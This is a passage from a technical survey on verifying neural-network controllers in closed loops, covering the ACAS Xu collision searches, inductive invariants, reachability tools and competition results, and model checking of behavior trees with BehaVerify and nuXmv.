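The network is still there in the closed-loop question, as a part of C, but now it runs repeatedly. No single turn of 3 degrees is dangerous in the example, and the outcome depends on how the turns add up. With five possible advisories per second, as in ACAS Xu, a one-minute encounter allows up to 5⁶⁰ sequences of advisories, or about 9 × 10⁴¹. (If a verifier over-approximates each step, its errors can also grow over time.)

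Because the controller stores its last turn, a proof also has to establish which states each network can inherit from the others. Until recently, the standard file format for verification problems couldn't express this because, as Ladner and colleagues explain, it had no way to state a property involving several networks, or several runs of one network. The new version, released in 2026, allows several networks in one property.

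The plant matters as much as the networks. If A and B control a far more agile aircraft that turns 30 degrees at a time, the same zigzag carries it past the obstacle at a distance of almost 1,300 feet. This system avoids the obstacle even though the networks and all their open-loop properties are unchanged.

A controller that avoids obstacles must also reach its destination. An aircraft that turned right every second would return to its starting point after 120 seconds and circle forever. Ruling this out requires a liveness property, which a drone would also violate by stopping short of its target. Verifiers that follow a system for a fixed number of steps usually check a version with a deadline, which turns arrival into a safety property. Akinwande and colleagues, for example, require a system to avoid the unsafe states at every step and to be in its goal region at some step before the end.

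### Searching backward from collisions

Bak and Tran tried to answer the closed-loop question for the ACAS Xu networks under favorable assumptions: the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship keeps its speed and follows every advisory immediately and exactly. Real encounters are more complicated, so a proof under these assumptions would be only a first step, but a collision would be a serious finding because noisy sensors or a slow pilot could not have caused it.

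An encounter in their model begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (about 11.5 miles) apart. It ends in a near mid-air collision, which counts as a failure, if they come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. The ownship may fly at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at up to 1,200.

Bak and Tran changed the system to round the state before each run of a network, rather than analyzing the networks layer by layer. The system rounds positions to a grid of 500 feet, speeds to steps of 100 feet per second and headings to steps of 1.5 degrees. All states in the same box of this grid lead to the same advisory, so one run of the network gives the advisory for the whole box. This works for a network of any size or type, as long as the number of boxes stays manageable. The rounded system is in effect a large lookup table, although the networks were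 meant to replace such a table.

The search starts from the collisions and works backward in time. For each box of collision states, it does the following:

1. Assume one of the five advisories was in force during the last second, and compute exactly where the aircraft were one second earlier.
2. Divide those earlier states into boxes. On each box, run the five networks that could have been active, one for each advisory that might have come before.
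3. Keep only the boxes on which a network really gives the assumed advisory.
4. Repeat from the boxes that remain.

If no boxes remain, no encounter ends in that collision. If the search reaches a box in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, it has found a path from an allowed start to a collision.

Only relative positions matter, so Bak and Tran could assume that the intruder is flying due east at the moment of collision. Four squares then cover the danger circle. There are 11 ranges of ownship speed, 12 of intruder speed, 240 of heading, five last advisories, and two vertical cases (the aircraft stay at the same altitude, or they lose their vertical separation during the encounter). This gives

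4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200

starting boxes. Working backward saves effort because the search ignores the many states that never lead to a collision. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) had worked forward and verified a simplified horizontal system, with smaller networks and both speeds fixed. According to Bak and Tran, that took 227 hours of processor time and 74 million boxes. With the same fixed speeds, their search proved the rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in 61 seconds, using 38,400 boxes. They had 128 virtual processors, so this was at most about two hours of processor time.

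### Collisions in the original system

With the full range of speeds, the search usually found a path to a collision within a minute. To check whether the rounding had caused the collisions, Bak and Tran replayed the starting states on the original networks without rounding, and the aircraft still collided.

In one case, an intruder flying at 1,100 feet per second approaches from behind an ownship flying at 114. The ownship is already clear of the intruder's path, but when the two are about 54,500 feet apart, the system commands a weak right turn. It keeps commanding right turns, without any zigzag, until the ownship is back in the intruder's path. They end up about 250 feet apart, a collision that would not have happened without the system. The system satisfies the property "command a turn" for almost a minute before the collision.

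Another collision, after 159 seconds, probably involves how the system represents angles. The direction to the intruder is a number from −180 to 180 degrees. This number jumps from one end of the range to the other when the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, although the real direction has hardly changed. At that moment the advisory switched from weak left to strong right, and Bak and Tran think the jump is the likely cause. A check of local robustness around either input would miss this because the two inputs are at opposite ends of the range.

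Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with the ownship's speed restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They also halved the grid steps for positions and speeds. This time they proved the rounded system safe, checking 3.7 million starting boxes in about 32 minutes. But between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found another collision in the original system, with the ownship flying at 964 feet per second.

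They also measured how well random testing would have done. For each of the two vertical cases, they ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters. With both aircraft at the same altitude, an average of 17.07 runs per batch were unsafe, or about one in 88,000. With changing vertical separation, the average was 0.07, or about seven unsafe runs in 150 million. In the same-altitude collisions, the ownship averaged 133 feet per second and the intruder 998. (One sentence in the paper swaps the slow and fast aircraft, but the figures are clear.) The simulations would have given a misleading picture of which ownship speeds are dangerous. In 150 million same-altitude runs, no collision involved an ownship faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882.

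The designers originally judged the system by simulation too, comparing the number of near collisions with and without it. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened, as with the intruder from behind.

### How far these results reach

The collisions are real failures of the original networks under the stated assumptions. But those networks belong to an early prototype, so the collisions don't show that the current ACAS Xu is unsafe. Much of the later research uses two open-source systems, one for horizontal and one for vertical advisories. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes these, too, as proofs of concept inspired by early prototypes.

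The safety proof for fast ownships is weaker evidence than the collisions, because it covers only the rounded system. The search runs the network at one point of each box, and the original network may give a different advisory elsewhere in the same box. Bak and Tran say that a safe rounded system doesn't imply a safe original. Their method is complete only in the sense that repeatedly halving the grid steps eventually either finds a real collision or proves the rounded system safe. They suggest building the rounding into the aircraft as a route to certification, so that the proof covers the system that flies. This usually reduces performance slightly.

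The model also checks for collisions only once a second, although two aircraft flying head-on, each at 1,200 feet per second, cross the 1,000-foot danger circle in about 0.4 seconds. Bak and Tran mention a standard remedy, enlarging the sets of states to cover the motion between checks, but their proof doesn't include it.

A later result seems at first to contradict theirs, but it relies on a coarse model. Serbinowska and colleagues combined their behavior tree for five ACAS Xu networks with a model of the two aircraft, and proved in about 50 seconds that the aircraft are never less than 200 feet apart. A closed-loop proof is only as good as its model of the loop, and their model rounds positions heavily, runs the networks only every six seconds, and checks the distance only at those times. They call it a proof of concept and warn that it cannot support any claim that ACAS Xu is correct.

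### When one step is enough

Some properties of a single step do guarantee safety for all time. They rely on an inductive invariant, which *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020) describes as a standard way to reason about programs with loops. To prove a system safe, one looks for a set of states I such that

- every allowed starting state is in I;
- if a state is in I, every state that can follow it is also in I;
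- no unsafe state is in I.

The system then starts in I and can never leave it, so it never becomes unsafe. Only the second condition involves the network, and it concerns a single step.

For the drone on the grid, "not in an obstacle" is inductive as long as the network never outputs the direction of an adjacent obstacle, so a property of single runs of the network was enough for that proof.

For the aircraft at the start of this section, "at least 500 feet from the obstacle" is not inductive, because an aircraft 900 feet away and flying straight at the obstacle will be about 400 feet away a second later, whichever way it turns. A better candidate is "a steady turn in one direction would still keep the aircraft at least 500 feet away". This is true at the start and after five turns of the zigzag, when turning right every second would keep the aircraft about 590 feet away. B then turns it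 left, and from there even a steady right turn brings it within about 340 feet of the obstacle. A verifier will therefore find the fault if it checks whether B can ever break this condition in one step, rather than just whether B commands a turn.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, turn this idea into a general method. One of their examples is a car with a network that controls its speed behind another car. In a simplified version, let p be the gap, v the speed at which the gap is closing, and b the strongest possible braking. The car can still avoid a crash if its stopping distance is shorter than the gap:

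v²/(2b) < p

Suppose b is 5 m/s², v is 10 m/s and p is 15 meters. The car needs 10 meters to stop, so the condition holds. If the network lets the car coast for a second, the gap shrinks to 5 meters, the car still needs 10, and a crash is unavoidable. If the network brakes fully for that second, the gap shrinks to 7.5 meters, but the car now needs only 2.5, so the condition still holds.

Engineers first specify which actions are permitted in each state, without involving a network, and prove that a controller that always chooses a permitted action keeps the car safe forever. They write the specification and proof in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that mix programs with continuous motion, so the proof also covers the moments between decisions. The network verifier then only has to show that the network's output is a permitted action whenever the invariant holds.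 This is an open-loop property, but unlike "command a turn", it comes from a proof about the plant.

Properties of this kind are harder for network verifiers than the usual ones because they contain nonlinear terms such as v², and most tools accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues approximate these terms with linear pieces, then check apparent counterexamples against the exact formula. They also have to break complicated conditions into simple queries. For their aircraft example, a naive method could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, while theirs produced about 19,000.

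The vertical open-source collision-avoidance system tells the pilot to climb or descend, and the previous advisory determines which network runs. Earlier studies had proved the system correct in some special cases and incorrect in others. Teuber and colleagues examined eight networks for an intruder in level flight, leaving aside "clear of conflict" advisories. The two networks that run after "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, which guarantees safety for an unlimited time if the encounter begins within the invariant. The other six failed. In one counterexample, the system has told the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and the next network advises a descent at the same rate. A near collision follows six seconds later. When the researchers allowed the intruder to climb or descend, they also found counterexamples for the two networks that had passed.

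*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) reports that networks of this family perform about as well as the lookup table in simulations. As with the horizontal networks, good average performance has not ruled out dangerous cases. However, a network can fail the check without putting any real flight in danger, because the invariant may contain states that the system never reaches.

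The main difficulty is finding an invariant. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* notes that no program can find one automatically for every system, so tools search only for invariants of particular forms. Teuber and colleagues took their aircraft invariant from earlier research on collision avoidance. Other researchers train a second network to represent the invariant, with positive outputs for states inside the set and negative outputs for states outside it. Training doesn't guarantee that the resulting set is invariant, so a verifier still has to check it. General-purpose solvers can do this check only for small networks with few inputs, so *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) uses linear bounds instead.

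Even with a candidate invariant, proving that the system never leaves it can be slow, because the proof must cover the network and the plant together. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, automatically split this task into smaller ones and cut the time in their case studies from hours to seconds. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of competition problems that takes the opposite approach. For nine control tasks with two to six state variables, its designers merged the invariant, the controller and the plant's equations into one large network. An ordinary network verifier can then check the step condition for every state in a bounded region.

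If nobody can find an invariant, the usual alternative is to follow the system forward from its starting states, one step at a time. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of an automated drug-delivery system, points out that tools that do this can give guarantees only for a limited period. That may be enough for an encounter between two aircraft, which lasts a few minutes, but a cruise control has to be safe however long the trip is.

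## Computing reachable states when a network steers a physical process

Forward reachability analysis covers all allowed starting states at once. A simulation computes one trajectory, but a verifier computes a set for each time step that contains every state the system could be in. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, no trajectory from an allowed starting state is unsafe during the steps covered.

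The reachable set, which contains every state the system could be in at a given time, usually has a complicated shape. Verifiers therefore compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains the reachable set and may also include states the system cannot reach. If the over-approximation avoids an obstacle, the system does too, but if they overlap, the check is inconclusive because the overlap may contain only unreachable states.

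### The basic procedure

Most tools describe the plant by a list of numbers, such as position, heading and speed, and a rule for how these numbers change in one time step. Akinwande and colleagues write the rule as

x(t+1) = x(t) + (F(x(t)) + B u(x(t)) + e) d

where

- x(t) is the state at step t;
- F(x) is the rate at which the state changes without any command (a moving car's position, for example, changes at the car's speed);
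- u(x) is the network's output, which consists of one or more commands;
- B is a matrix of constants that determines how strongly each command affects each state variable;
- e is a disturbance, such as wind, which may take any value in a given range;
- d is the length of the time step.

The verifier then proceeds as follows:

1. Enclose the allowed starting states in a simple set, usually a box.
2. Bound the network's output over this set, using bound propagation.
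3. Push the set, the output bounds and all allowed disturbances through the equation. This gives a new set that contains every possible next state.
4. Check the new set against the unsafe states, and return to step 2 with it.

To prove that the system reaches its goal, the verifier looks for a time step at which the whole reachable set lies inside the goal region. This test can fail even if every run reaches the goal. If a car passes through the goal at step 8 from some initial states and at step 12 from others, the whole set may never be inside the goal at once.

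### Network and plant together

Suppose a robot moves along a straight track, and x is its position in meters, with 0 at the center. A tiny network sets its velocity to

u(x) = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x)

This equals −x, so the robot always moves toward the center. With F = 0, B = 1, no disturbance and a step of half a second, its next position is x − 0.5x = x/2. A robot that starts within 1 meter of the center is within half a meter after one step and within a millimeter after ten.

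A verifier that treats the network and plant separately, and passes only ranges between them, computes a much wider range of positions. For x between −1 and 1, the network's output u is also between −1 and 1, so the verifier computes a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the next position, x + 0.5u. The upper limit combines x = 1 with u = 1, although the network's output at x = 1 is −1. The same error recurs at every step, and after ten steps the verifier can bound the robot's position only to within about 58 meters of the center.

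Linear bounds avoid this, as they do inside a single network. On the same interval, ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2 and ReLU(x) ≥ x, so u ≤ (1 − 3x)/2. The next position is then

x + 0.5u ≤ x + (1 − 3x)/4 = (1 + x)/4 ≤ 0.5

The lower limit is −0.5 by the same argument, so the range is exact.

Real plants are harder to analyze because their equations contain products, sines and cosines. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, uses one type of set for both the network and the plant. CROWN-Reach bounds the network with linear functions and the plant with polynomials that carry an error margin. It then combines the two, which passes on more information than ranges alone. CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues presented in September 2026, puts the plant's equations into the form that network verifiers already use.

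Take the term "speed times cosine of heading", which gives a car's motion in one direction. CLIPPER computes a lower and an upper value at each point of a grid, chosen so that the surfaces through these values enclose the term. It then picks a slope a and computes

b = the smallest value of L(p) − a·p over all grid points p

where L(p) is the lower value at p. The plane a·x + b touches the lower surface from below and never crosses it. A matching plane lies above the term. These planes play the same role as the straight lines that enclose a ReLU, so a single calculation can pass through network and plant alike. Li and colleagues likewise hand alpha-beta-CROWN the whole one-step function, plant included, and get back a box around all possible next states.

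### Wrapping

Putting a new box around the set after every step has a cost of its own. Imagine a square with sides of length 1, and a plant that turns every state by 45 degrees around the square's center at each step. (A weight on a spring behaves roughly like this if one plots its velocity against its position.) The turned square stands on one corner, and the smallest upright box around it has sides of length √2. The next step turns this box, and the box around the result has sides of length 2. After 20 steps the side length is

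(√2)²⁰ = 1,024

and the area has grown about a million-fold, although the true set is still a square with sides of length 1. Researchers call this the wrapping effect. It has nothing to do with the network, and a perfect network verifier would not prevent it.

Cutting the starting square into smaller squares helps, but each one still grows 1,024-fold. To keep the sides of the final boxes to length 1, the verifier would have to start with about a million squares.

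A better remedy is a shape that can turn. A zonotope consists of all points

c + s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₖgₖ

where c is its center, the g's are fixed arrows, and each s may take any value from −1 to 1. The square is a zonotope with two arrows. To turn it, the verifier turns the arrows, and nothing grows. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which also allow products such as s₁s₂ and can therefore be curved. This suits a car with an uncertain heading, whose possible positions form an arc. CLIPPER reports its sets as boxes, and Akinwande and colleagues think this is why CORA did better than their tool on vehicles that turn.

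### Fifty steps in one query

The verifier can also avoid the boxes by chaining the steps together and bounding the state at step 50 directly in terms of the starting state. This preserves the connections between steps, but the query has to contain a copy of the network for each step. A network with 300 ReLUs, the size of an ACAS Xu network, becomes a query with

300 × 50 = 15,000

CLIPPER uses boxes by default and switches to chained bounds at the steps where the boxes are too loose to prove the requirement.

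The figure of 15,000 overstates the difficulty if the starting set is small, because most neurons are then either active for every state in the set or inactive for every state. In one of CLIPPER's test cases, a network with 500 ReLUs steers a car for 50 steps, and Akinwande and colleagues found only seven undecided neurons in the first pass. CLIPPER's branch-and-bound search never split a neuron in any of their 12 main test cases, because most of the looseness came from the plant's equations.

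It split the state instead, sometimes in the middle of a run. A verifier for a single network can split only the inputs and the neurons, but a verifier for a closed loop can also split the intermediate states. In two of the cases, the researchers compared splitting at any step with splitting only the starting states, using 96 pieces each time. Splitting at any step made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller.

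Networks with memory, whose neurons also receive values from the previous step, raise the same choice between exactness and size. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) compute exact sets for such networks without unrolling them. They use hybrid zonotopes, which include switches that are either −1 or 1, so one formula can describe many separate pieces. Each ReLU whose input could be negative or positive adds a switch, and k switches can produce up to 2ᵏ pieces. Zhang and Xu therefore let the user limit the number of switches. If a neuron's input lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the ReLU's graph and the straight line joining its endpoints enclose a triangle of area |l|u/2. The neurons with the largest triangles keep their switches, because relaxing them would lose the most precision, and the others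 get linear bounds.

### Switching

With five possible commands at each step, there are 5²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10¹³ possible sequences over 20 steps, but a verifier rarely has to consider them all. If the network gives the same command for every state in the current set, the verifier only has to follow that command for that step.

When the set of reachable states straddles a boundary between commands, the verifier has to split it and follow each part separately. For example, if the ACAS Xu network outputs "weak left" for some states in the set and "strong left" for the others, the two groups turn at different rates, and a different network runs next for each. If every part splits in two at each step, there are more than a million parts after 20 steps. Merging parts keeps the number down, but a box around two parts also contains the space between them, where there may be no reachable states. A sensible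 compromise is to merge only parts with the same last advisory, so that a single network runs next for each merged part.

The main comparison of closed-loop tools is ARCH-COMP, an annual competition that publishes results without ranking the participants. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round for systems with neural controllers, in which four tools attempted 12 problems. Only one problem, an open-source vertical collision-avoidance system with nine networks, involves switching between networks. CORA and JuliaReach do not support such switching, so their developers wrote special algorithms for it. CROWN-Reach checks at each step that only one advisory is possible.

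The starting sets are tiny, with the intruder 129 to 133 feet below the ownship and the ownship descending at one of four exact speeds. The requirement also covers every acceleration the pilot may choose, and many advisories allow three options per second. The tools fixed this choice in advance, always taking either the middle option or the one that brings the aircraft closest together. The ownship stayed out of the danger zone for two of the four speeds with the middle option, and for only one with the other. The violations are real, but each proof covers only one sequence of choices out of up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 in ten seconds.

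### Results on the competition problems

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER against CORA and four other tools on 12 cases from the 2025 competition. They converted every case to discrete time, so that the state jumps from one step to the next as in the equation above. In four cases the requirement appears to be false, because simulated runs violated it. For those four, a tool counted as successful if it computed the reachable sets.

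By this count CLIPPER solved ten cases. It proved six of the eight requirements that hold and computed reachable sets for the four that do not hold. CORA solved eight cases, five of them with proofs. No tool solved the quadrotor or the spacecraft docking. The last column of the table gives the best result in the 2026 competition, where the plants move in continuous time.

| Case | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | Continuous time, 2026 |
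|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | proved, 0.5 s | proved, 60 s | proved |
| Cart on a spring, network 1 | 4 | 20 | proved, 0.7 s | proved, 2 s | proved |
| Cart on a spring, networks 2 and 3 | 4 | 10 | sets only | sets only | proved |
| Car driving to a target | 4 | 50 | proved, 79 s | proved, 13 s | proved |
| Pendulum | 2 | 20 | sets only | sets only | proved |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | sets only | no result | violated |
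| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | proved, 3.5 s | no result | proved |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | no result | no result | proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | no result | no result | no result |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 30 | proved, 865 s | proved, 265 s | proved |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 30 | proved, 106 s | proved, 7 s | proved |

The choice of sets greatly affects how hard it is to verify the quadrotor. In the 2026 competition, CORA proved in 33 seconds that the quadrotor reaches the right altitude. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes and split the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers made the range of each starting position and velocity 100 times narrower.

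Docking looks easier, with only four state variables and a linear plant. Sasaki and colleagues blame the requirement, which limits the spacecraft's speed by a nonlinear formula:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

The starting set almost reaches the speed limit. With both position coordinates at 70 and both velocity components at 0.28, the speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so an over-approximation that adds 0.008 to the speed violates the requirement. JuliaReach verified a version with half the range of starting velocities, where the initial speed is at most 0.198.

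Training can also greatly affect how long the analysis takes. The two navigation networks are the same size, and both steer a robot around an obstacle to a goal. The developers trained one in the ordinary way, on single points, and the other on whole sets of states. In continuous time, CORA took 412 seconds for the ordinary network and about 2 seconds for the other.

All the networks in the competition are small, with at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. Verifiers can handle far larger networks in isolation, including the image classifier VGG-16. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the repeated interaction between network and plant is part of the reason for this gap. In their example, a network balancing a pole on a cart acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds. Only CORA proved anything about this system, and only after its developers cut each starting range to 40% of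 its width. The set of solved problems has barely changed since 2025.

Akinwande and colleagues also tested CLIPPER on a larger network, which brakes a car using simulated camera images. Earlier researchers had divided the combinations of distance and speed into 10,000 cells and could not settle 3,868 of them. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these. In nearly all of those, the car would stop in time even if the network never braked, so those proofs did not depend on the images.

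### Three models of time

In the table, the requirement fails in discrete time but holds in continuous time for the pendulum and two of the cart's networks. These results don't contradict each other because the discrete and continuous versions are different systems. The discrete version uses the forward Euler method, which assumes that the state keeps changing at its current rate for the whole step, and so replaces a curved path with straight segments.

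The cart on the spring shows what can go wrong. Let p be its position and v its velocity. Without the network's influence, p changes at rate v and v at rate −p, so the cart swings back and forth forever and p² + v² stays constant. An Euler step of length d gives

p′ = p + vd,  v′ = v − pd,  so p′² + v′² = (1 + d²)(p² + v²)

The discrete cart's swings therefore grow at every step, by about 0.1% when d = 0.05 and by 41% when d = 1.

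Akinwande and colleagues list a step of one second for the cart's first network, which must keep the position between −2 and 2. If the cart starts with p = 0.65 and v = −0.65, the equations give (p, v) = (0, −1.3), then (−1.3, −1.3), then (−2.6, 0). The network acts only through a rotating weight, which can change the velocity by at most 0.1 per step, too little to keep the cart in bounds. Yet CLIPPER, CORA and three other tools certified this case. The runs probably used a shorter step, but the model as published contradicts the result.

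The pendulum's network normally runs every 0.05 seconds and holds its command in between. The tool immrax cannot model this, so it analyzes a third version of the pendulum, in which the network reacts continuously. This version violates the requirement, while the other three tools proved the requirement for the version that holds its commands. These verdicts may all be correct because they concern different models, but only one of the models can match the real pendulum's computer.

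### What no tool can do

Reachability for general hybrid automata is undecidable, which means that no program can determine for every such automaton whether it ever reaches a given state. This is because a hybrid automaton can simulate a computer. It can store a whole number n as the continuous value 2⁻ⁿ. Halving the value then adds one to n, doubling it subtracts one, and n is zero exactly when the value is 1. Two such counters and a finite list of modes are enough to run any program. A general method for deciding reachability would therefore also decide whether any given program ever stops, which is impossible.

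Reachability can be easier to compute for restricted classes of systems. It is decidable for timed automata, for example, whose continuous variables are all clocks running at the same speed. Fixing the number of steps also helps. If the network then uses only ReLUs and the plant's equations are piecewise linear, there are finitely many combinations of active neurons and switches, and linear programming can check each one. A time limit alone is not always enough, because some automata switch infinitely often in a finite time, like an idealized bouncing ball whose bounces get shorter and shorter.

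A proof for a limited number of steps sometimes extends to all time. If the reachable set at one step lies inside the set from an earlier step, the system never leaves the states the verifier has already covered, and the sets together form an invariant. The robot on its track meets this condition after one step, since everything between −0.5 and 0.5 is also between −1 and 1.

Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, studied the verification of neuro-symbolic agents that perceive the world through a ReLU network and choose their actions by symbolic rules. They had already shown that verification is undecidable for such systems if the requirement has no time limit, so they considered only requirements with a fixed number of steps.

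They also allowed requirements about strategy, such as "the ownship's pilot can ensure safety after three steps, whatever the intruder's pilot does". Verifying these requirements is decidable but PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe that this is harder than verifying a single ReLU network. The difficulty seems to come from the alternation between the two sides' choices rather than from repetition. For a simpler model with one neural agent in an unpredictable environment, Akintunde and colleagues report that proving a condition after a fixed number of steps is coNP-complete, as is proving a property of one network, although the query grows with each step.

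The method was tested on two aircraft, each with its own set of nine collision-avoidance networks. Each pilot could choose between two accelerations every second, which allows 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations in five seconds. The ownship was descending and the intruder climbing. With the intruder about 10 feet above the ownship, the single-query version of the method took 0.08 seconds to check the strategy requirement for one step, 4 seconds for two steps and 17 minutes for three. It gave no answer for four steps within an hour. With the intruder about 50 feet above, it checked five steps in under ten seconds.

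## Model checking behavior trees that contain neural networks

Continuous quantities such as speed cause much of the trouble in computing reachable states. If every variable has only finitely many values, a program can explore the system until no new states turn up, and its verdict then holds for all time. The drone on its ten-by-ten grid is a system of this kind. There are 100 possible squares for the drone, 100 for the target, five possible last actions, and a marker that is true or false, which makes at most

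100 × 100 × 5 × 2 = 100,000

states.

This exhaustive, automatic exploration is called model checking. A model checker takes a formal model and a specification, and either confirms that the specification holds or produces a counterexample. Serbinowska and colleagues built BehaVerify to model check behavior trees. It translates a tree, its environment and its networks into one finite model, and a separate program, nuXmv, checks that model.

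### How nuXmv explores a model

nuXmv comes from the Fondazione Bruno Kessler, an Italian research institute. Cavada, Cimatti and colleagues, in *The NUXMV Symbolic Model Checker*, list several industrial uses, including checks of the interlocking software that keeps trains off conflicting tracks.

To check an invariant, a model checker can start from the set R₀ of allowed starting states and repeat one step:

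Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ and every state that can follow a state in Rₖ

Because the model is finite, the set eventually stops growing. It then contains exactly the reachable states, and the invariant holds if the drone is not in an obstacle in any of them.

For the liveness property "the drone eventually reaches the target on every path", the checker can work backward. Let Z₀ be the set of states in which the drone is at its target. Then

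Zₖ₊₁ = Zₖ and every state whose possible next states all lie in Zₖ

Z₃, for example, contains the states from which the drone is certain to arrive within three ticks. Once the sets stop growing, every state outside the last one has at least one path on which the drone never arrives.

Listing states one by one would be slow in larger models, so BehaVerify uses nuXmv's methods based on binary decision diagrams. Each diagram represents a set of states, with each state encoded as a row of bits. It consists of yes-or-no tests on those bits, and tests that lead to the same results are merged. The set of all states in which the drone's marker is true needs only one test, even though it may contain 50,000 states. A set with no pattern can need a huge diagram. The time a check takes therefore depends on how regular the sets are, as well as on how many states they contain.

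### From the tree to the model

A BehaVerify user writes one file containing the tree, the code for its leaves, the rules for the environment, and the specifications. Each variable has a limited range, such as the whole numbers from 0 to 19. Where the environment can change in more than one way, as when a new target appears, the file lists all the options and nuXmv checks every one. The first version, which Serbinowska and colleagues presented in 2022, automatically translated only the nodes that control the order of execution, and users had to fill in the leaves by hand.

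BehaVerify also generates Python code from the same file, and this code has controlled underwater vehicles and quadcopters. The proof is about the nuXmv model, so it applies to the robot's program only if both translations are correct. Serbinowska and colleagues test this by generating a third version in Haskell and comparing its behavior with the other two.

### One transition per tick

The obvious way to model a behavior tree is to treat each visit to a node as a separate transition. The tick traced earlier for the drone's tree had seven node visits, after which the environment moved the drone, so this model would need eight transitions for one move. A tree with 100 nodes could need more than 100 transitions per tick.

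BehaVerify instead works out the result of the whole tick and makes it a single transition, a technique that its developers call fastforwarding. The difficulty is that a variable can change in the middle of a tick. BehaVerify therefore gives each variable several stages. For the drone's last action, they are:

- a₀, the value at the start of the tick;
- a₁, which is "stay put" if "request a target" ran, and otherwise a₀;
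- a₂, which is the network's answer if "move" ran, and otherwise a₁.

a₁ and a₂ follow from the state at the start of the tick, so the model defines them with formulas instead of extra variables. Storing all three stages as variables with five values each would give 5³ = 125 combinations instead of five. Only a free choice inside a tick, such as a leaf that may pick any direction, needs its own variable.

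Fastforwarding loses no information. By assumption, the environment does not change during a tick, and each node runs at most once, in an order that the tree fixes. The result of a tick can therefore be computed by substituting one formula into the next. A specification can still refer to a value from the middle of a tick by naming its stage.

To measure the benefit, Serbinowska and colleagues ran both kinds of model in the same tool, on the same trees, with a limit of five minutes. The times below are for a property in Computation Tree Logic:

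| Nodes in the tree | One transition per tick | One transition per node visit |
|---|---|---|
| 71 | 0.02 s | 0.62 s |
| 135 | 0.06 s | 4.62 s |
| 263 | 0.11 s | 53.03 s |
| 519 | 0.24 s | no result |
| 2,055 | 2.24 s | no result |

The step-by-step model is slow partly because it records which node is active and the status of each leaf. For a tree with 263 nodes, it has about 2 × 10⁶⁸ possible states, although only about 74,000 are reachable. The fastforwarded model has 1,032 possible states. Checking the two models gave the same result whenever both checks finished. Some checks are still slow with fastforwarding, and one for a property in Linear Temporal Logic, another common notation, took 154 seconds on the largest tree.

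These test trees contain no network, and their only variables are a counter and a Boolean (true-or-false) value, so they are a best case for the technique. The drone's tree has just five nodes, and its variables matter far more than its nodes. This was also true of the other group's drone controller, the one with the battery fault. When Serbinowska and colleagues moved that controller's memory from the nodes to the blackboard, the number of reachable states fell from about 7.5 million to 95,000, and the time needed to prove a limit on the drone's height from 87 seconds to half a second.

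### Putting the network into the model

Serbinowska and colleagues compared two encodings of a network in 2025. (They also tried floating-point numbers, the format in which networks usually run, but found them too inefficient.)

The fixed-point encoding copies the network's arithmetic into the model. Each weight is stored as a whole number, with a fixed number of its digits treated as coming after the decimal point. With six digits, three of them after the point, 1.25 becomes 001250 and 0.4 becomes 000400. Their product is 500000, and shifting it three digits to the right gives 000500, which stands for 0.5. With four digits after the point, the product would be 12,500 × 4,000 = 50,000,000, which doesn't fit in six digits. BehaVerify uses bits instead of decimal digits, but they can overflow in the same way. The user has to allow enough bits, because after an overflow nuXmv would be checking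 a different network from the real one.

In the table encoding, BehaVerify runs the network on every possible input in advance and writes each output into a table in the model, so the model contains none of the network's weights or arithmetic. One row might read "drone at (3, 2), target at (7, 2): right".

On the smaller of two grids, the researchers measured these times for building and checking the model:

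| Neurons | Invariant, fixed point | Invariant, table | Liveness, fixed point | Liveness, table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53.15 s | 0.07 s | 54.27 s | 0.20 s |
| 200 | 96.36 s | 0.06 s | 96.51 s | 0.19 s |
| 300 | 153.37 s | 0.07 s | 153.89 s | 0.19 s |

Building the model took nearly all the time in the fixed-point runs. Checking the finished model took about 0.01 seconds for the invariant and about 0.15 seconds for the liveness property. Using more bits added little time. Going from 100 to 140 bits per number added about a second for the largest network, so the researchers advise users to choose more bits than they strictly need.

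The table's times stay flat because its size depends only on the number of possible inputs. For a grid that is m squares wide and m squares high, there are m² positions for the drone and m² for the target, so

number of rows = m² × m² = m⁴

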